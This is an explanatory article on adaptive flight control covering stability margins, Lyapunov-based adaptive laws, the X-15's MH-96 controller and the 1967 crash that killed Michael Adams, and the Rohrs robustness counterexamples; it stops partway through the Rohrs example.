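# Adaptive flight control: its stability, its certification and what it teaches about AI that learns

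## How adaptive flight controllers work

An adaptive flight controller is an automatic control system that changes its own settings in flight, based on measurements of how the aircraft responds. Engineers use one when they cannot describe the aircraft well enough in advance or when its behavior may change in flight, for example because it flies over a very wide range of speeds and altitudes or because a control surface jams. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) traces the idea to work in the 1950s on autopilots for high-performance aircraft. The X-15, an American rocket-powered research aircraft, gave adaptive control a demanding flight test in the 1960s.

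Control engineers call the system they are controlling the plant. Here the plant is the aircraft, including its actuators (the hydraulic devices that move the control surfaces) and its sensors. Unlike an ordinary controller, which follows fixed rules, an adaptive controller keeps revising its rules. This makes it much harder to determine whether the plant and controller together will stay stable.

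### One axis, one loop

Roll is a good place to start, because a single equation describes it fairly well. Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control*, a lecture course by a Boeing engineer, writes it as

p' = L_p p + L_δ δ

where p is the roll rate, p' is how fast the roll rate is changing, and δ is the deflection of the ailerons, the surfaces on the wings that roll the aircraft. L_p measures how strongly the air damps the roll, and L_δ how effective the ailerons are.

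A gyroscope measures the roll rate p. The flight computer subtracts p from the rate the pilot has commanded, multiplies the difference by a factor K, called the gain, and deflects the ailerons by the result. This is feedback, because the ailerons affect the roll and the roll affects the ailerons. Åström and Murray (2008), in *Feedback Systems*, warn that ordinary cause-and-effect reasoning about such loops tends to become circular, which is why the field relies heavily on mathematics. A high gain corrects errors quickly and makes the response less sensitive to gusts and to errors in the designer's estimates of L_p and L_δ.

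Delays in the actuator, the sensor filters and the computer limit how large K can be, though the roll equation alone sets no limit. If the aircraft is rocking from side to side and the corrections arrive half a cycle late, a phase lag of 180 degrees, each correction pushes in the same direction as the motion it should oppose. If the signal also comes back around the loop at least as large as it started, the rocking continues or grows, and the loop is unstable.

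Stability margins measure how far a loop is from that point. One of Åström and Murray's examples can represent a roll loop with an overall gain of 3 and three equal lags (airframe, actuator, sensor filter) of one second each. Real actuators are far quicker, but these values keep the arithmetic simple. When the loop oscillates at 1.73 radians per second, the total lag reaches 180 degrees and the loop returns 3/8 of each swing. The gain could therefore rise by a factor of 8/3, or 2.67, before the oscillation sustained itself, and this factor is the gain margin. At 1.04 radians per second, the loop returns swings at full size with a lag of 138.3 degrees. The phase margin is the remaining 41.7 degrees. The time-delay margin is 0.7 seconds, the pure delay that would add those 41.7 degrees of lag.

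Åström and Murray consider gain margins of 2 to 5 and phase margins of 30 to 60 degrees reasonable. They also describe a loop with a gain margin of 266 and a phase margin of 70 degrees that still oscillates badly after every command, because a modest change in gain and phase together would make it unstable. The margins therefore need some care in interpretation even for linear systems, where doubling the command doubles the response and changes nothing else.

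### From thick air to near vacuum

The force a control surface can produce rises with dynamic pressure, which is half the air density times the square of the speed. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) reports that dynamic pressure on X-15 flights with the adaptive system ranged from practically zero to 1,889 pounds per square foot. At the top of the climb, the control surfaces were ineffective, so small rocket motors turned the aircraft instead.

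In the roll equation, the aileron effectiveness L_δ varies, and the loop's total gain is K multiplied by L_δ. If L_δ rose in proportion to dynamic pressure and nothing else changed, a loop with a gain margin of 2.67 at 700 pounds per square foot would be unstable at 1,889. If the designer tuned it at 1,889 instead, it would have about a nineteenth of its intended gain at 100 and would respond sluggishly. The real variation is more complicated. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky note in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* that the X-15's aerodynamic coefficients also changed substantially with Mach number and with angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air.

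A fixed gain can work over such a range, and two of the three X-15s flew with fixed-gain systems. Dydek and colleagues report that pilots generally rated the adaptive system equal or better, with the biggest difference on re-entry, when conditions changed fastest. The benefit of a variable gain was better handling at the edges of the flight envelope.

The usual way to vary the gain is gain scheduling, which Jacklin (2008), in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, describes as the most prevalent technique in use. Engineers design an ordinary controller, work out a set of gains for each of many flight conditions, and store the sets in a table. In flight the computer looks up the set for the current airspeed, altitude and configuration. At any one constant condition the result is a conventional controller, so engineers can check each entry by simulation and flight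 test, margins included. (Moving between entries needs its own checks, since the changing gains can themselves affect the motion.)

A gain schedule responds only to the flight condition. If an aircraft loses half an aileron, its airspeed and altitude are the same as before, so the computer keeps using the gains for an intact wing. Jacklin notes that nobody can tabulate every possible degree of damage. A schedule also depends on good air data, and the X-15 pilots used their pressure-derived airspeed and altitude readings only below Mach 2 and 80,000 feet. One attraction of adaptive control for NASA was that the controller would not need such readings, because it would work from the aircraft's own response.

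### Adapting directly or indirectly

A flight controller can adapt in two broad ways. In indirect adaptation, it first estimates the aircraft's parameters (in roll, L_p and L_δ) and then computes its gains from the estimates. In direct adaptation, it adjusts the gains without this estimate, using the error between the desired and actual responses. Landau, Lozano and colleagues (2011) add in *Adaptive Control* that direct adaptation is possible only for special types of plant model and control strategy, where the designer can arrange the equations so that the controller's own parameters are the unknowns.

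Indirect adaptation is closer to how an engineer would do the job by hand. It usually relies on certainty equivalence, which means computing the gains as though the estimates were true. This is dangerous because the estimates can be wrong. For example, a controller that divides by its estimate of aileron effectiveness will produce enormous commands if the estimate passes through zero on its way to the right value. In his lectures, Lavretsky calls for explicit protection against this. He also considers any scheme that depends on the estimates converging to be unreliable unless the inputs meet a condition discussed below.

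In 1958 a group led by Whitaker proposed an early version of the direct approach, which became known as the MIT rule. It changes each parameter in whichever direction reduces the error, at a speed proportional to the error and to the error's sensitivity to that parameter. This is gradient descent, and Annaswamy and Fradkov point out that the pattern-recognition research of those years, from which neural networks grew, used the same kind of algorithm. In a control loop the rule can become unstable, especially when there is enough lag between measuring the error and adjusting the parameters. From the mid-1960s, researchers including Parks first wrote down the stability proof they wanted, then chose the adaptive law (the rule that updates the parameters) to make the proof work.

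### The simplest case in full

The method fits on a page when there is only one unknown. Let x be the roll rate, and scale the control u so that its effect is exactly 1:

x' = ax + u

The constant a is unknown. If it is positive, the aircraft diverges when left alone. The designer wants it to behave like a reference model, a simulated ideal aircraft with roll rate xm that receives the same command r:

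xm' = −m xm + r, with m positive

The control is u = −kx + r, where k is the adjustable gain, so the controlled aircraft obeys x' = (a − k)x + r. Some value of k would make this identical to the model, namely k* = a + m. The controller cannot compute k*, since a is unknown. What it can do is follow the adaptive law

k' = g(x − xm)x

where g is a positive number that sets the speed of adaptation. The law is sensible on its face. When the aircraft is rolling to the right faster than the model, x − xm and x are both positive, so k rises and opposes the roll more strongly. When the aircraft lags behind the model the product is negative, and k falls.

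Write e for the tracking error x − xm. Subtracting the model from the aircraft and substituting a = k* − m gives

e' = −me − (k − k*)x

The first term shrinks the error. The second is the damage done by the wrong gain. To show that the damage stays under control, the proof uses a method that the Russian mathematician Alexander Lyapunov published in 1892. It generalises a remark about energy: a mechanical system that keeps losing energy must eventually settle. Here the stand-in for energy is a quantity V that counts both kinds of wrongness, in the tracking and in the gain:

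V = e²/2 + (k − k*)²/(2g)

Its rate of change is

V' = e e' + (k − k*)k'/g
= −me² − (k − k*)xe + (k − k*)xe
= −me²

The adaptive law was designed to make the two awkward terms cancel. k* appears in the proof but not in the controller, so the designer doesn't need to know its value.

Since V' is never positive, V never rises above its starting value, so e and k stay bounded. If the command r is bounded, then xm, x and the rate at which e changes are bounded too. Barbalat's lemma is needed to show that e goes to zero, because V could in principle level off while e kept fluctuating. The lemma is that if a quantity settles to a limit and its slope does not change too abruptly, the slope must go to zero. The slope of V is −me², which cannot change too abruptly because e and its rate of change are bounded. So e goes to zero, and the aircraft ends up following the model whatever the value of a.

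That is a strong result for an aircraft the designer knows so little about, but it doesn't establish how long the process takes. It also holds for every positive g, however large, which should raise suspicion. If the error starts at zero, the proof bounds the worst later error by |k(0) − k*|/√g, so raising g to speed up adaptation seems to have no drawback. Jacklin reports that in practice high adaptation gains often produce high-frequency oscillation, and that engineers can usually find the right compromise between speed and oscillation only in high-fidelity simulation.

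### Tracking without learning

The proof does not show that k reaches k*. V' contains e but not k − k*, so once the error is gone, the gain stops changing, even if it has not reached k*.

The equations can be solved exactly when the pilot commands nothing, the model starts at rest and k starts at 0. If a gust gives the aircraft an initial roll rate x0, the roll rate decays to zero and k settles at a + √(a² + g x0²). With a = 1, m = 4 and g = 2, the ideal gain is 5, but k settles at 2.73 if x0 is 1 and at 6.74 if x0 is 4. The tracking error goes to zero in both cases, even though both gains are wrong. After the smaller gust, the aircraft would recover from the next disturbance at a rate of about 1.7 per second, compared with 4 for the model, until further adaptation changed k.

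Any steady non-zero command solves this problem when there is a single unknown, because only k = k* then gives the right roll rate, but it is not enough when there are two. One of Lavretsky's examples has the plant x' = x + 3u, the model xm' = −4xm + 4r, and a controller that adapts one gain on x and another on r. The ideal gains are −5/3 and 4/3. Under a constant command, however, any two gains that add up to −1/3 hold the aircraft at exactly the right rate, so the controller cannot determine which pair is ideal. When the command is a sine wave, both gains converge to their ideal values in Lavretsky's simulation.

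The general condition is persistent excitation. The signals that multiply the unknown parameters form a vector v. The input is persistently exciting if there are a fixed length of time T and a positive number α such that, over every stretch of length T, the integral of v vᵀ exceeds α times the identity matrix. This means the input keeps testing every combination of parameters. For linear systems, one sine wave in the command is enough for every two parameters. Lavretsky gives no such rule for nonlinear systems, but includes an example with a nonlinear plant, six adapted parameters and a command made of four sine waves, one more than the linear rule would require. The tracking was good, but the parameter estimates were poor.

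Ordinary flying supplies little excitation, since an aircraft in cruise flies for hours with little change. Without excitation, Lavretsky warns, noise can make the parameters drift slowly while tracking stays accurate, until there is a sudden failure. The controller can add a test signal, but Jacklin notes that this improves learning and worsens steady control. The alternative is to switch learning off whenever the error is small. A controller of an uncertain system has to probe it to learn about it, but also has to be cautious to keep it stable, a conflict that the Soviet theorist Feldbaum named "dual control" in 1960.

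### What the proof takes for granted

The cancellation in V' depends on several assumptions. The first-order equation must be the right one, with a constant a, and an ideal gain k* must exist. The designer must also know the sign of the control effect, that is, which way the aircraft rolls when the ailerons move. With the sign reversed, the two awkward terms add where they should cancel. (Roger Nussbaum showed in 1983 that a controller can manage without the sign by sweeping its gain back and forth between positive and negative values, ever more widely, until the plant settles. It is hard to imagine a test pilot agreeing to this.)

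There must be no outside disturbance. If a steady gust adds a term d to the roll equation, V' becomes −me² + ed, which is positive whenever e has the same sign as d and is smaller in magnitude than d/m. Within that range, V can grow and k can drift with it.

Finally, the plant must have no unmodeled dynamics, meaning real behaviour, usually fast, that the equations leave out. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) observed in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* that existing proofs for controllers of this type all required the designer to know the plant's relative degree, roughly the number of lags between command and response. If the designer overlooks a single actuator lag, that number is wrong.

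The effect of such a lag depends on the pilot's commands. An aircraft with linear equations and a fixed gain forms a linear loop, whose stability doesn't depend on the commands it receives. Once the gain adapts, the loop contains the product kx, in which both factors vary, so the loop is no longer linear even though the aircraft still is. Doubling all the signals quadruples the gain's rate of change, k' = g(x − xm)x, so large commands make the controller adapt faster.

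Take the same numbers as before (a = 1, m = 4, g = 2), give the actuator a lag of a tenth of a second, and let the pilot hold a steady roll rate X. With k fixed at its ideal value of 5, the loop is stable for every X. With adaptation running, small deviations from the steady roll follow the characteristic equation

0.1s³ + 0.9s² + 4s + 2X² = 0

and they die out only if 0.9 × 4 is greater than 0.1 × 2X², which means X below 4.24. If x is in degrees per second, the aircraft is stable in a steady roll at 4 degrees per second. At 5, any small deviation grows into an oscillation of about one cycle per second. Raising g to 20 for faster adaptation brings the limit down to 1.34. No single gain margin or phase margin can describe this loop, because its distance from instability changes with what the pilot asks it to do.

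## The X-15 adaptive controller and the 1967 crash

The third X-15 flew with an adaptive controller that had no stability proof. Honeywell designed the controller, the MH-96, several years before Parks and others began to derive adaptive laws from proofs. The design was based on the idea that the best gain is the highest one at which the loop remains stable, so the system raised the gain until the loop was about to oscillate and then tried to keep it there. Dydek and colleagues note that Honeywell first developed the MH-96 for the X-20 Dyna-Soar, a planned military spaceplane. After trials of adaptive systems in F-94 and F-101 fighters, the US Air Force ordered a version for the X-15 in June 1959. That version first flew on December 20, 1961.

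### At the edge of oscillation

The pilot's stick commanded a rate of pitch or roll. That command went through a reference model, a first-order lag with a time constant of half a second in pitch and a third of a second in roll. The time constant is the time the model takes to make about 63% of the change to a newly commanded rate. The system subtracted the aircraft's measured rate from the model's, multiplied the difference by a variable gain, and sent the result to a servo, which positioned the large hydraulic actuators in the tail. The X-15 had no ailerons. The left and right halves of its horizontal tail moved together for pitch and in opposite directions for roll.

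A separate device, the gain changer, set the gain. Thompson and Welsh, in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, describe how it worked. A band-pass filter took the servo signal and let through only the part near the natural frequency of the servo-actuator loop, where instability would first appear. A rectifier turned that part into a steady voltage proportional to the size of the oscillation. If the voltage was above a fixed reference, motors turned the gain down, and if it was below, they turned the gain up. Dydek and colleagues, who later rebuilt the system in simulation, write the gain changer's input as

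y = |G δ| − k_set

where δ is the controller's output, G is the band-pass filter and k_set is the largest acceptable oscillation. A positive y lowers the gain.

When undisturbed, such a loop settles into a faint limit cycle, an oscillation that sustains itself at a fixed size and frequency. The gain at which this happens is the critical gain. If the aircraft descends into air where its tail is twice as effective, the loop's total gain doubles, the oscillation grows, and the gain changer cuts K to about half its earlier value. This keeps the product of K and the control effectiveness constant without a gain table or air data, but it sacrifices stability margin. Åström and Murray's reasonable range for the gain margin starts at 2, while the MH-96 was designed to keep its margin as close to 1 as possible, which left almost no room for the gain to rise further.

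The MH-96 had a reference model, but it used the difference between the aircraft's response and the model's only to move the control surfaces, not to adjust the gain. The Lyapunov argument for model-reference adaptive control therefore does not apply to it. Instead, the design assumed that a small oscillation at one frequency would show how close the loop was to instability.

The designers also treated a high gain as a sign that the aircraft had left the useful atmosphere. In near vacuum the tail has almost no effect, so the oscillation dies away and the gain climbs to its maximum. When the average gain passed 90% of its maximum, the system armed the reaction controls (the small rocket motors) and blended them with the tail surfaces, so the pilot could use the same stick inside and outside the atmosphere. When the average fell below 60%, the system disarmed them to save fuel.

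### Sixty-five flights

The MH-96 flew 65 times, including seven acceptance flights, and reached 354,200 feet. The hardware was dependable. NASA counted two persistent failures that affected performance, and the pilot noticed only one of them. Maintenance technicians found eight more failed components that had made no difference in flight. The system tolerated failures partly because it was adaptive. Each axis had two channels, and if one failed, the gain changer in the other would act to replace the missing gain. Fixed-gain channels ran in parallel and set a minimum for the total gain.

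In an appendix to NASA's report, a pilot called the aircraft "vastly superior" to the fixed-gain X-15s in ballistic flight and re-entry. The pilot considered the lighter workload its main benefit. The aircraft was stable at any dynamic pressure and angle of attack, which left time for checking instruments and even for sightseeing. With the fixed-gain system, re-entry usually brought oscillations in pitch and yaw that took the pilot's whole attention. Their frequency rose as the air thickened, so a badly timed correction could easily make them worse. The MH-96, with its higher gain, damped out most of these oscillations before the deceleration built up.

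The MH-96 also tolerated large errors in the aerodynamic data. On the X-15 simulator, engineers varied the aircraft's pitch stability and its tendency to roll in a sideslip until nobody could fly it unaided. The handling was still acceptable with the MH-96 operating near the critical gain.

The MH-96 had little apparent benefit in the rest of the flight envelope. It held the damping ratio, a measure of how quickly oscillations die out, at about 0.5. The fixed-gain system let the ratio vary but kept it above 0.3 at reasonable dynamic pressures, and the pilots could not feel the difference. Thompson and Welsh concluded that adaptive systems offered no substantial improvement in handling, even for an aircraft with the X-15's performance. Their assessment is less favorable than the appendix's, though the two agree about re-entry.

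Most of the pilots' complaints concerned features that a fixed-gain system could also have had. Because the stick commanded a pitch rate, the nose stayed where it was as the aircraft slowed, and during landing the pilot had to push the stick when pulling it would have felt natural. *Investigation of Stability and Control Shortcomings of the North American X-15* (Lorenzo, Grandhi and Takahashi, 2025) examines a 1962 flight, the fourth with the MH-96, on which Neil Armstrong pushed the stick forward while an automatic mode was holding the angle of attack. The two commands conflicted, Armstrong temporarily lost control in roll and yaw, and the aircraft skipped back out of the atmosphere.

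### Where the gain went wrong

Thompson and Welsh report that the gain was seldom at its critical value, although this mattered to the pilot only in extreme cases.

The gain was often too low. Turbulence, structural vibration, electrical noise and sharp stick movements all contain some energy at the frequency the band-pass filter let through. The gain changer could not distinguish this energy from approaching instability, so it cut the gain. During development, engineers found that a sharp stick input in ballistic flight could lower the gain enough to turn off the reaction controls. They added a high-pass filter and a limiter to reduce the effect of large, slow stick movements, and they changed the arming logic to allow for dips in gain. These changes did little to address electrical noise. NASA documented one case in which noise degraded the system so badly that the pilot switched from the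 blended controls to the manual reaction controls.

On re-entry the gain was often too high. The X-15 entered the atmosphere with its gain at maximum, and the gain should have dropped as the tail became effective again. But slack in the mechanical linkage could absorb small servo movements before they reached the surfaces. The loop was then effectively open, and the gain changer had no oscillation to measure. When a disturbance took up the slack, the loop closed with a gain above the critical value. On the simulator, this shook the pilot's controls. Engineers limited the speed of the servos and made the gain fall faster once shaking began, so that pilots no longer noticed it. In NASA's flight data, the gain is still well above critical during entry.

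On an earlier flight, the fixed-gain damper had made the horizontal tail resonate at its structural frequency, and the MH-96 had much higher gains. Late in development, engineers therefore added a deep notch filter, which blocks signals in a narrow band around that frequency. The filter also added phase lag at lower frequencies, which made the loop less stable and produced limit cycles. The engineers compromised by letting more signal through at the structural frequencies, which reduced the lag, and by lowering the whole range of gains.

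The tail surfaces could also move no faster than 26 degrees per second. An actuator at its maximum speed is in rate saturation and falls behind its command, which adds more lag. In one simulator test, the aircraft followed a small roll command very well, but a large one drove the surfaces to their rate limit and caused a large sideslip. Because the same surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, a pitch command that used all the available speed left none for roll.

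The most dangerous failure involved saturation of the electronics. The servos could move the surfaces only 15 degrees either way from their trimmed position, but the pilot could command more through the stick's mechanical connection to the actuators. A large or rapid command drove the electronic signal to its limit and held it there. The signal could not then carry a small oscillation as well, so the band-pass filter had nothing to pass on. In response, the gain changer raised the gain past the critical value, and the loop became unstable. On two flights this made the X-15 briefly uncontrollable in roll. NASA describes one of them, which started with a fairly modest pitch command and some simultaneous roll.

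### November 15, 1967

Major Michael Adams of the US Air Force was to fly the third X-15 to 250,000 feet. The *X-15 Operations Flight Report* lists eight purposes for the flight. One involved a traversing probe, a motor-driven instrument in the right wingtip pod that had never run on a high-altitude flight. Barshi, Statler and Orr give the timeline to the second in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*.

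Adams dropped away from the B-52 carrier aircraft at 10:30:07. One minute later, at about 90,000 feet, the probe's motor drive began to arc, causing an electrical disturbance that lasted until 10:33:53. Warning lights came on for the inertial computer and the instruments, and Adams reported them at 10:31:28. The noise also kept driving the MH-96's gains down. This would have mattered little in the atmosphere, because the X-15 handled acceptably even at minimum gain. In near vacuum, however, a low gain disarmed the reaction controls. Thompson and Welsh show from the flight data that the reaction controls stayed off for the whole ballistic part of the flight except for brief intervals. Nothing in the cockpit indicated that they were off, and by bad luck they had just come back on each time Adams was due to begin a maneuver, so the aircraft responded as expected.

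At 10:31:34 Adams switched the attitude indicator to a precision mode for the coming tasks. He also changed the source of several readings, including angle of attack and altitude, to the system whose warning light was on. He then rocked the wings as planned, but banked farther than specified, and the nose began to drift slowly to the right. At about 10:32:26 the pitch and roll servos disengaged, and he re-engaged them within about five seconds. At 10:32:51 the flight controller called the peak, at about 261,000 feet.

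At 10:33:05 Adams took direct control of the reaction rockets with a separate left-hand stick. He apparently misread the attitude indicator, and his inputs turned the aircraft further from its heading. The MH-96's own reaction controls would have resisted the turn if they had been armed. By the time the X-15 had descended to 240,000 feet, it was pointed at right angles to its flight path, and it entered a spin at about Mach 5. Adams reported the spin at 10:34:01.

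During the spin, Adams mostly held the tail surfaces and the reaction rockets against the rotation. After about ten seconds, a circuit designed to detect a failed gyroscope cut off the yaw damper in response to the high yaw rate, again without alerting the pilot. The large commands and rapid rotation also masked the oscillation that the gain changers needed to measure, and all the gains rose to their maximum.

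The aircraft came out of the spin after three turns, at 10:34:30 and about 120,000 feet, in an inverted dive. Air density rises more than fifteenfold over the next 60,000 feet of descent, so the pitch gain had to fall fast, but it stayed high. At 10:34:37 the pitch loop went into a limit cycle that swept the tail surfaces back and forth through 20 degrees at their maximum speed, leaving Adams without effective control or damping in pitch or roll. The aircraft pitched violently until the loads exceeded its structural limits. It began to break up at 10:34:54, and Adams was killed.

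### An untested probe and a misread display

Barshi and colleagues trace the accident to decisions made before the flight. Managers did not class experimental equipment as critical to flight, so they did not require environmental tests of it, and nobody had established whether the probe would arc at altitude. The more immediate cause, in the researchers' view, was that neither the aircraft's systems nor ground control alerted Adams to the control problems and false data.

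Ground control had plenty of evidence that something was wrong. The telemetry became erratic as soon as the arcing began, and its altitude and velocity readings disagreed with radar. During the wing-rocking maneuver, one member of the ground team saw unusually large servo movements and told the flight controller that Adams was having a control problem. The flight controller also acknowledged Adams's reports of the warning lights and the lost dampers, but kept reassuring him. At 10:33:25, 36 seconds before Adams reported the spin, the flight controller told him the aircraft was a little high but in good shape. Two seconds after Adams reported the spin, the flight controller replied about an experiment and a camera. Barshi and colleagues think the aircraft would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted the mission when the malfunctions appeared.

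They support this sequence with strong evidence, including telemetry, a history of the MH-96's gains and the radio transcript. What Adams saw and believed is harder to establish. The same needles had different meanings in the indicator's two modes, and Adams's inputs after 10:33:05 are good circumstantial evidence that he was reading them as he would in the normal mode. The original accident board also considered disorientation, and according to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*, it recommended screening future X-15 pilots for vertigo and putting a heading display in the control room. Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation affected Adams during the climb or the experimental maneuvers.

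They also conclude that Adams forgot to disengage the MH-96 when he switched to the left-hand stick, and that disengaging it would probably have prevented the limit cycle. But disengaging it would also have carried a serious risk. According to NASA's 1971 report, an X-15 without stability augmentation was unlikely to survive entry from high altitude. Adams would have needed the MH-96 again less than a minute and a half later.

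This review emphasizes people and procedures, but it also states that the limit cycle induced by the MH-96 controller produced the loads that destroyed the aircraft.

### A modern controller in simulation

Control theorists have been more interested in whether a better adaptive law would have saved the flight. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky examined this question in a thesis, a conference paper and then a journal article, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010). The IEEE Control Systems Society gave the article its magazine's Outstanding Paper Award in 2011. Dydek's thesis, *Guaranteed Margins and Performance for an Adaptive Flight Control System* (2007), makes the bold claim that all of the nearly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with a modern controller.

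The simulation has a full nonlinear model of the aircraft, a reconstruction of the MH-96 and an outer loop that replaces the pilot and steers toward a planned altitude and speed. At 80 seconds, the simulation cuts the effectiveness of the right half of the horizontal tail by 80% to represent the electrical disturbance. With the MH-96, the heading drifts by about 15 degrees, and the aircraft leaves its planned path near the peak, then dives in a spin. A limit cycle appears in the gain changer's input.

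The redesigned controller has a conventional part and an adaptive part. The conventional part uses gains worked out at ten points along the planned trajectory. The adaptive part assumes that, near each point, the aircraft follows

x' = Ax + BΛu + d

where x contains the aircraft's fast motions plus some accumulated errors, u is the control after any limit on surface position, and d is a constant disturbance. Λ holds the effectiveness of each control: 1 for a healthy one and 0.2 for the damaged tail surface. The controller doesn't know Λ. It adjusts a set of parameters θ according to

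θ' = −Γ ω e_uᵀ P B sign(Λ)

with an extra term that pulls θ back if it grows past a fixed bound. Here ω contains the measured states and a constant, Γ sets the speed of adaptation, and P comes from the stability proof. This is the many-variable relative of the law k' = g(x − xm)x. The important change is in e_u, which is the tracking error minus the part that the position limits caused. If a surface has reached its stop, the controller does not keep adapting in response to an error it cannot correct. In the simulation, the redesigned controller survives the failure that defeats the MH-96 and completes the maneuver with performance close to normal.

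The simulated failure only weakly resembles the real one, so the simulation is weak evidence that this would have saved Adams. Dydek and colleagues state that recorded flight data from the crash were not available, and they reconstructed events from the radio transcript. But in 1970 Thompson and Welsh published traces from the flight, including altitude, attitude, servo position and pitch gain. They describe noise that lowered the gains and disarmed the reaction controls, and later a limit cycle in which the two halves of the tail moved together. They do not mention a tail surface losing most of its effectiveness.

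Another problem is that the actuator model limits the surfaces' position, to 30 degrees either way, but not their rate. At the 90-hertz natural frequency that Dydek gives, a simulated surface would respond to a 10-degree step at up to about 2,600 degrees per second, a hundred times faster than the real one could move. Rate saturation was central to the final limit cycle, so the simulation cannot show whether the new controller would have avoided it.

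The redesign also needs the angle of attack and the sideslip angle as inputs. NASA describes both readings as unreliable at high altitude, and on this flight Adams was getting them from a malfunctioning system. The stability analysis holds for motions near the planned trajectory, and a spinning aircraft is far from it. In the simulated accident, the aircraft never comes out of its spin, whereas the real X-15 recovered from its spin and broke up in the dive that followed.

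The work does show that a modern design can handle a sudden, lopsided loss of control effectiveness that a gain-changing controller like the MH-96 cannot. It also describes its simulated failure as a set of conditions that may have led to the crash, which is more cautious than its headline claim.

### Whether adaptation broke the aircraft

NASA reopened the case in 2014. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the crash as the first and only aerospace flight accident with loss of crew on a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system, and sets out to resolve lingering questions about how the aircraft's systems failed. A companion paper, *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014), uses reconstructed flight data and analysis and simulation of the MH-96, which are a better basis for explaining the controller's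 behavior than a radio transcript. In 2017, Jeb Orr, a control engineer who also worked on NASA's Space Launch System rocket, concluded that adaptation was not a causal factor and blamed the structural filters, whose designers had not taken rate saturation into account.

The mechanism is plausible, and a rough calculation shows how large the effect was. At 26 degrees per second, the surfaces took 0.77 seconds to sweep through 20 degrees, so the final limit cycle took about 1.5 seconds per cycle and repeated about eleven times before the break-up. Suppose the command was a smooth wave of 15 degrees either way, the most the servos could command. The surfaces moved only 10 degrees either way, and they reversed each time the returning command met them at 10 degrees, 48 degrees of phase after its peak. Rate saturation alone would therefore have added a lag of about 48 degrees, which is most or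 all of the phase margin of a typical well-designed loop. The notch filter had already used up part of that margin. Engineers who checked the filters only with small signals, which the actuators can follow, would have missed the problem.

A fixed gain of the same size, with the same filters and actuators, could produce the same oscillation. *Operational Experiences and Characteristics of the X-15 Flight Control System* (Tremant, 1962) reports limit cycles in the X-15's fixed-gain system too, mainly in roll, at high dynamic pressure and high gain.

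But the size of the gain mattered, and the adaptive system set it. With half the gain, the same pitching motion would have produced a command of 7.5 degrees either way. To follow it, the surfaces would have needed a peak speed of about 31 degrees per second, and they would nearly have kept up, with little extra lag. Thompson and Welsh attribute the high gain to commands that prevented the gain changer from reducing it as dynamic pressure rose. Their discussion of the simulations that followed the accident also concentrates on the fact that neither the system nor the pilot reduced the gain. Orr's argument therefore explains why the loop was so vulnerable better than it shows that the adaptive system was not at fault.

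Adaptation also played a part before the spin. Electrical noise could disarm the reaction controls only because it could lower the gain, which the arming logic depended on. A designer could have avoided this by arming the controls with a different signal or a switch, so the fault was in using the gain as an altitude sensor. But designers could not have used the gain this way in a system with fixed gains.

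Thompson and Welsh's judgment, just over two years after the crash, seems about right. They blamed the loss only partly on adaptation. Faster servos, separate surfaces for pitch and roll, or an electric stick with no mechanical connection could have prevented the final saturation. But they wrote that the adaptive feature "cannot be absolved", because in theory it was supposed to work despite such practical compromises. Some operational aircraft were already flying with adaptive systems by then, and Thompson and Welsh doubted that these aircraft needed them. Fixed gains had given the X-15 satisfactory handling beyond Mach 6, and where one gain was not enough, a designer could switch between several fixed values.

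## The Rohrs counterexamples

By 1980 control theorists had stability proofs of the kind Honeywell lacked for the MH-96. They had proved that several families of adaptive controllers would follow their reference models however wrong their initial gains were. Charles Rohrs, a doctoral student at MIT, then simulated those controllers on plants that differed slightly from the plants in the proofs, and the controllers went unstable. In these simulations, now known as the Rohrs counterexamples, a plant with one slow lag and two fast ones was enough to cause instability, without any spins or jammed control surfaces.

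### What theorists had proved by 1980

A Lyapunov proof is easiest when the plant is first-order and the controller can measure its whole state. During the 1970s theorists extended the method to higher-order plants where the controller measures only an output. Rohrs and colleagues cite results by Narendra and Valavani, Feuer and Morse, Egardt, and several others, most of them published between 1978 and 1980. (Lena Valavani also supervised Rohrs's thesis with Michael Athans, so she helped to break an algorithm that she had helped to invent.)

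All these proofs assumed that the plant's relative degree was known. Its exact definition uses the transfer function, which describes a linear plant as a ratio of two polynomials in a variable s. The roots of the denominator are the plant's poles, the roots of the numerator are its zeros, and the relative degree is the number of poles minus the number of zeros. The simple lag 2/(s + 1), for example, has one pole and no zeros, so its relative degree is one. Substituting s = jω, where j is the square root of −1, shows how much the plant shrinks and delays a wave at ω radians per second. For a stable plant with stable zeros, the delay at very high frequencies approaches 90 degrees if the relative degree is one, 180 if it is two and 270 if it is three.

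The proofs also assumed an upper limit on the number of poles. The versions for digital controllers assumed that the delay in the plant was a known whole number of sampling periods. None of the proofs allowed for disturbances.

The relative degree matters because an adaptive controller contains two loops. The first is the ordinary feedback loop, in which the plant's output returns through the gains. In the second, wrong gains cause a tracking error, and the adaptive law uses that error to change the gains. The proofs split this second loop into two parts. The adaptation part is passive, meaning that the integral of its input times its output is never negative, so, roughly speaking, it cannot give out more energy than it has taken in. The other part is the plant under fixed, ideal gains. It had to be positive real, which implies that it never delays a sine wave by more than 90 degrees. Two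 such parts form a stable loop however large their gains are.

A designer could arrange for the second half to be positive real if they knew the relative degree, but not if they had overlooked a fast lag. Rohrs and colleagues point out that models of physical systems are very inaccurate about phase lag at high frequencies.

### One slow lag and two fast ones

In the main counterexample, the designer believes that the plant is 2/(s + 1), a lag with a time constant of one second and a steady gain of 2. The real plant is

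2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229)

The second factor acts much like two more lags of about a fifteenth of a second each. At 1 radian per second, it shrinks a wave by less than 1% and delays it by 7.5 degrees, so an engineer who tested the plant with slow inputs could easily miss it. The reference model is 3/(s + 3), and the control is

u = k_y y + k_r r

where y is the measured output and r is the command. The adaptive laws are k_y' = −ey and k_r' = −er, where e is the tracking error. Without the fast lags, the ideal gains would be −1 and 1.5. The simulations start nearby, at −0.65 and 1.14.

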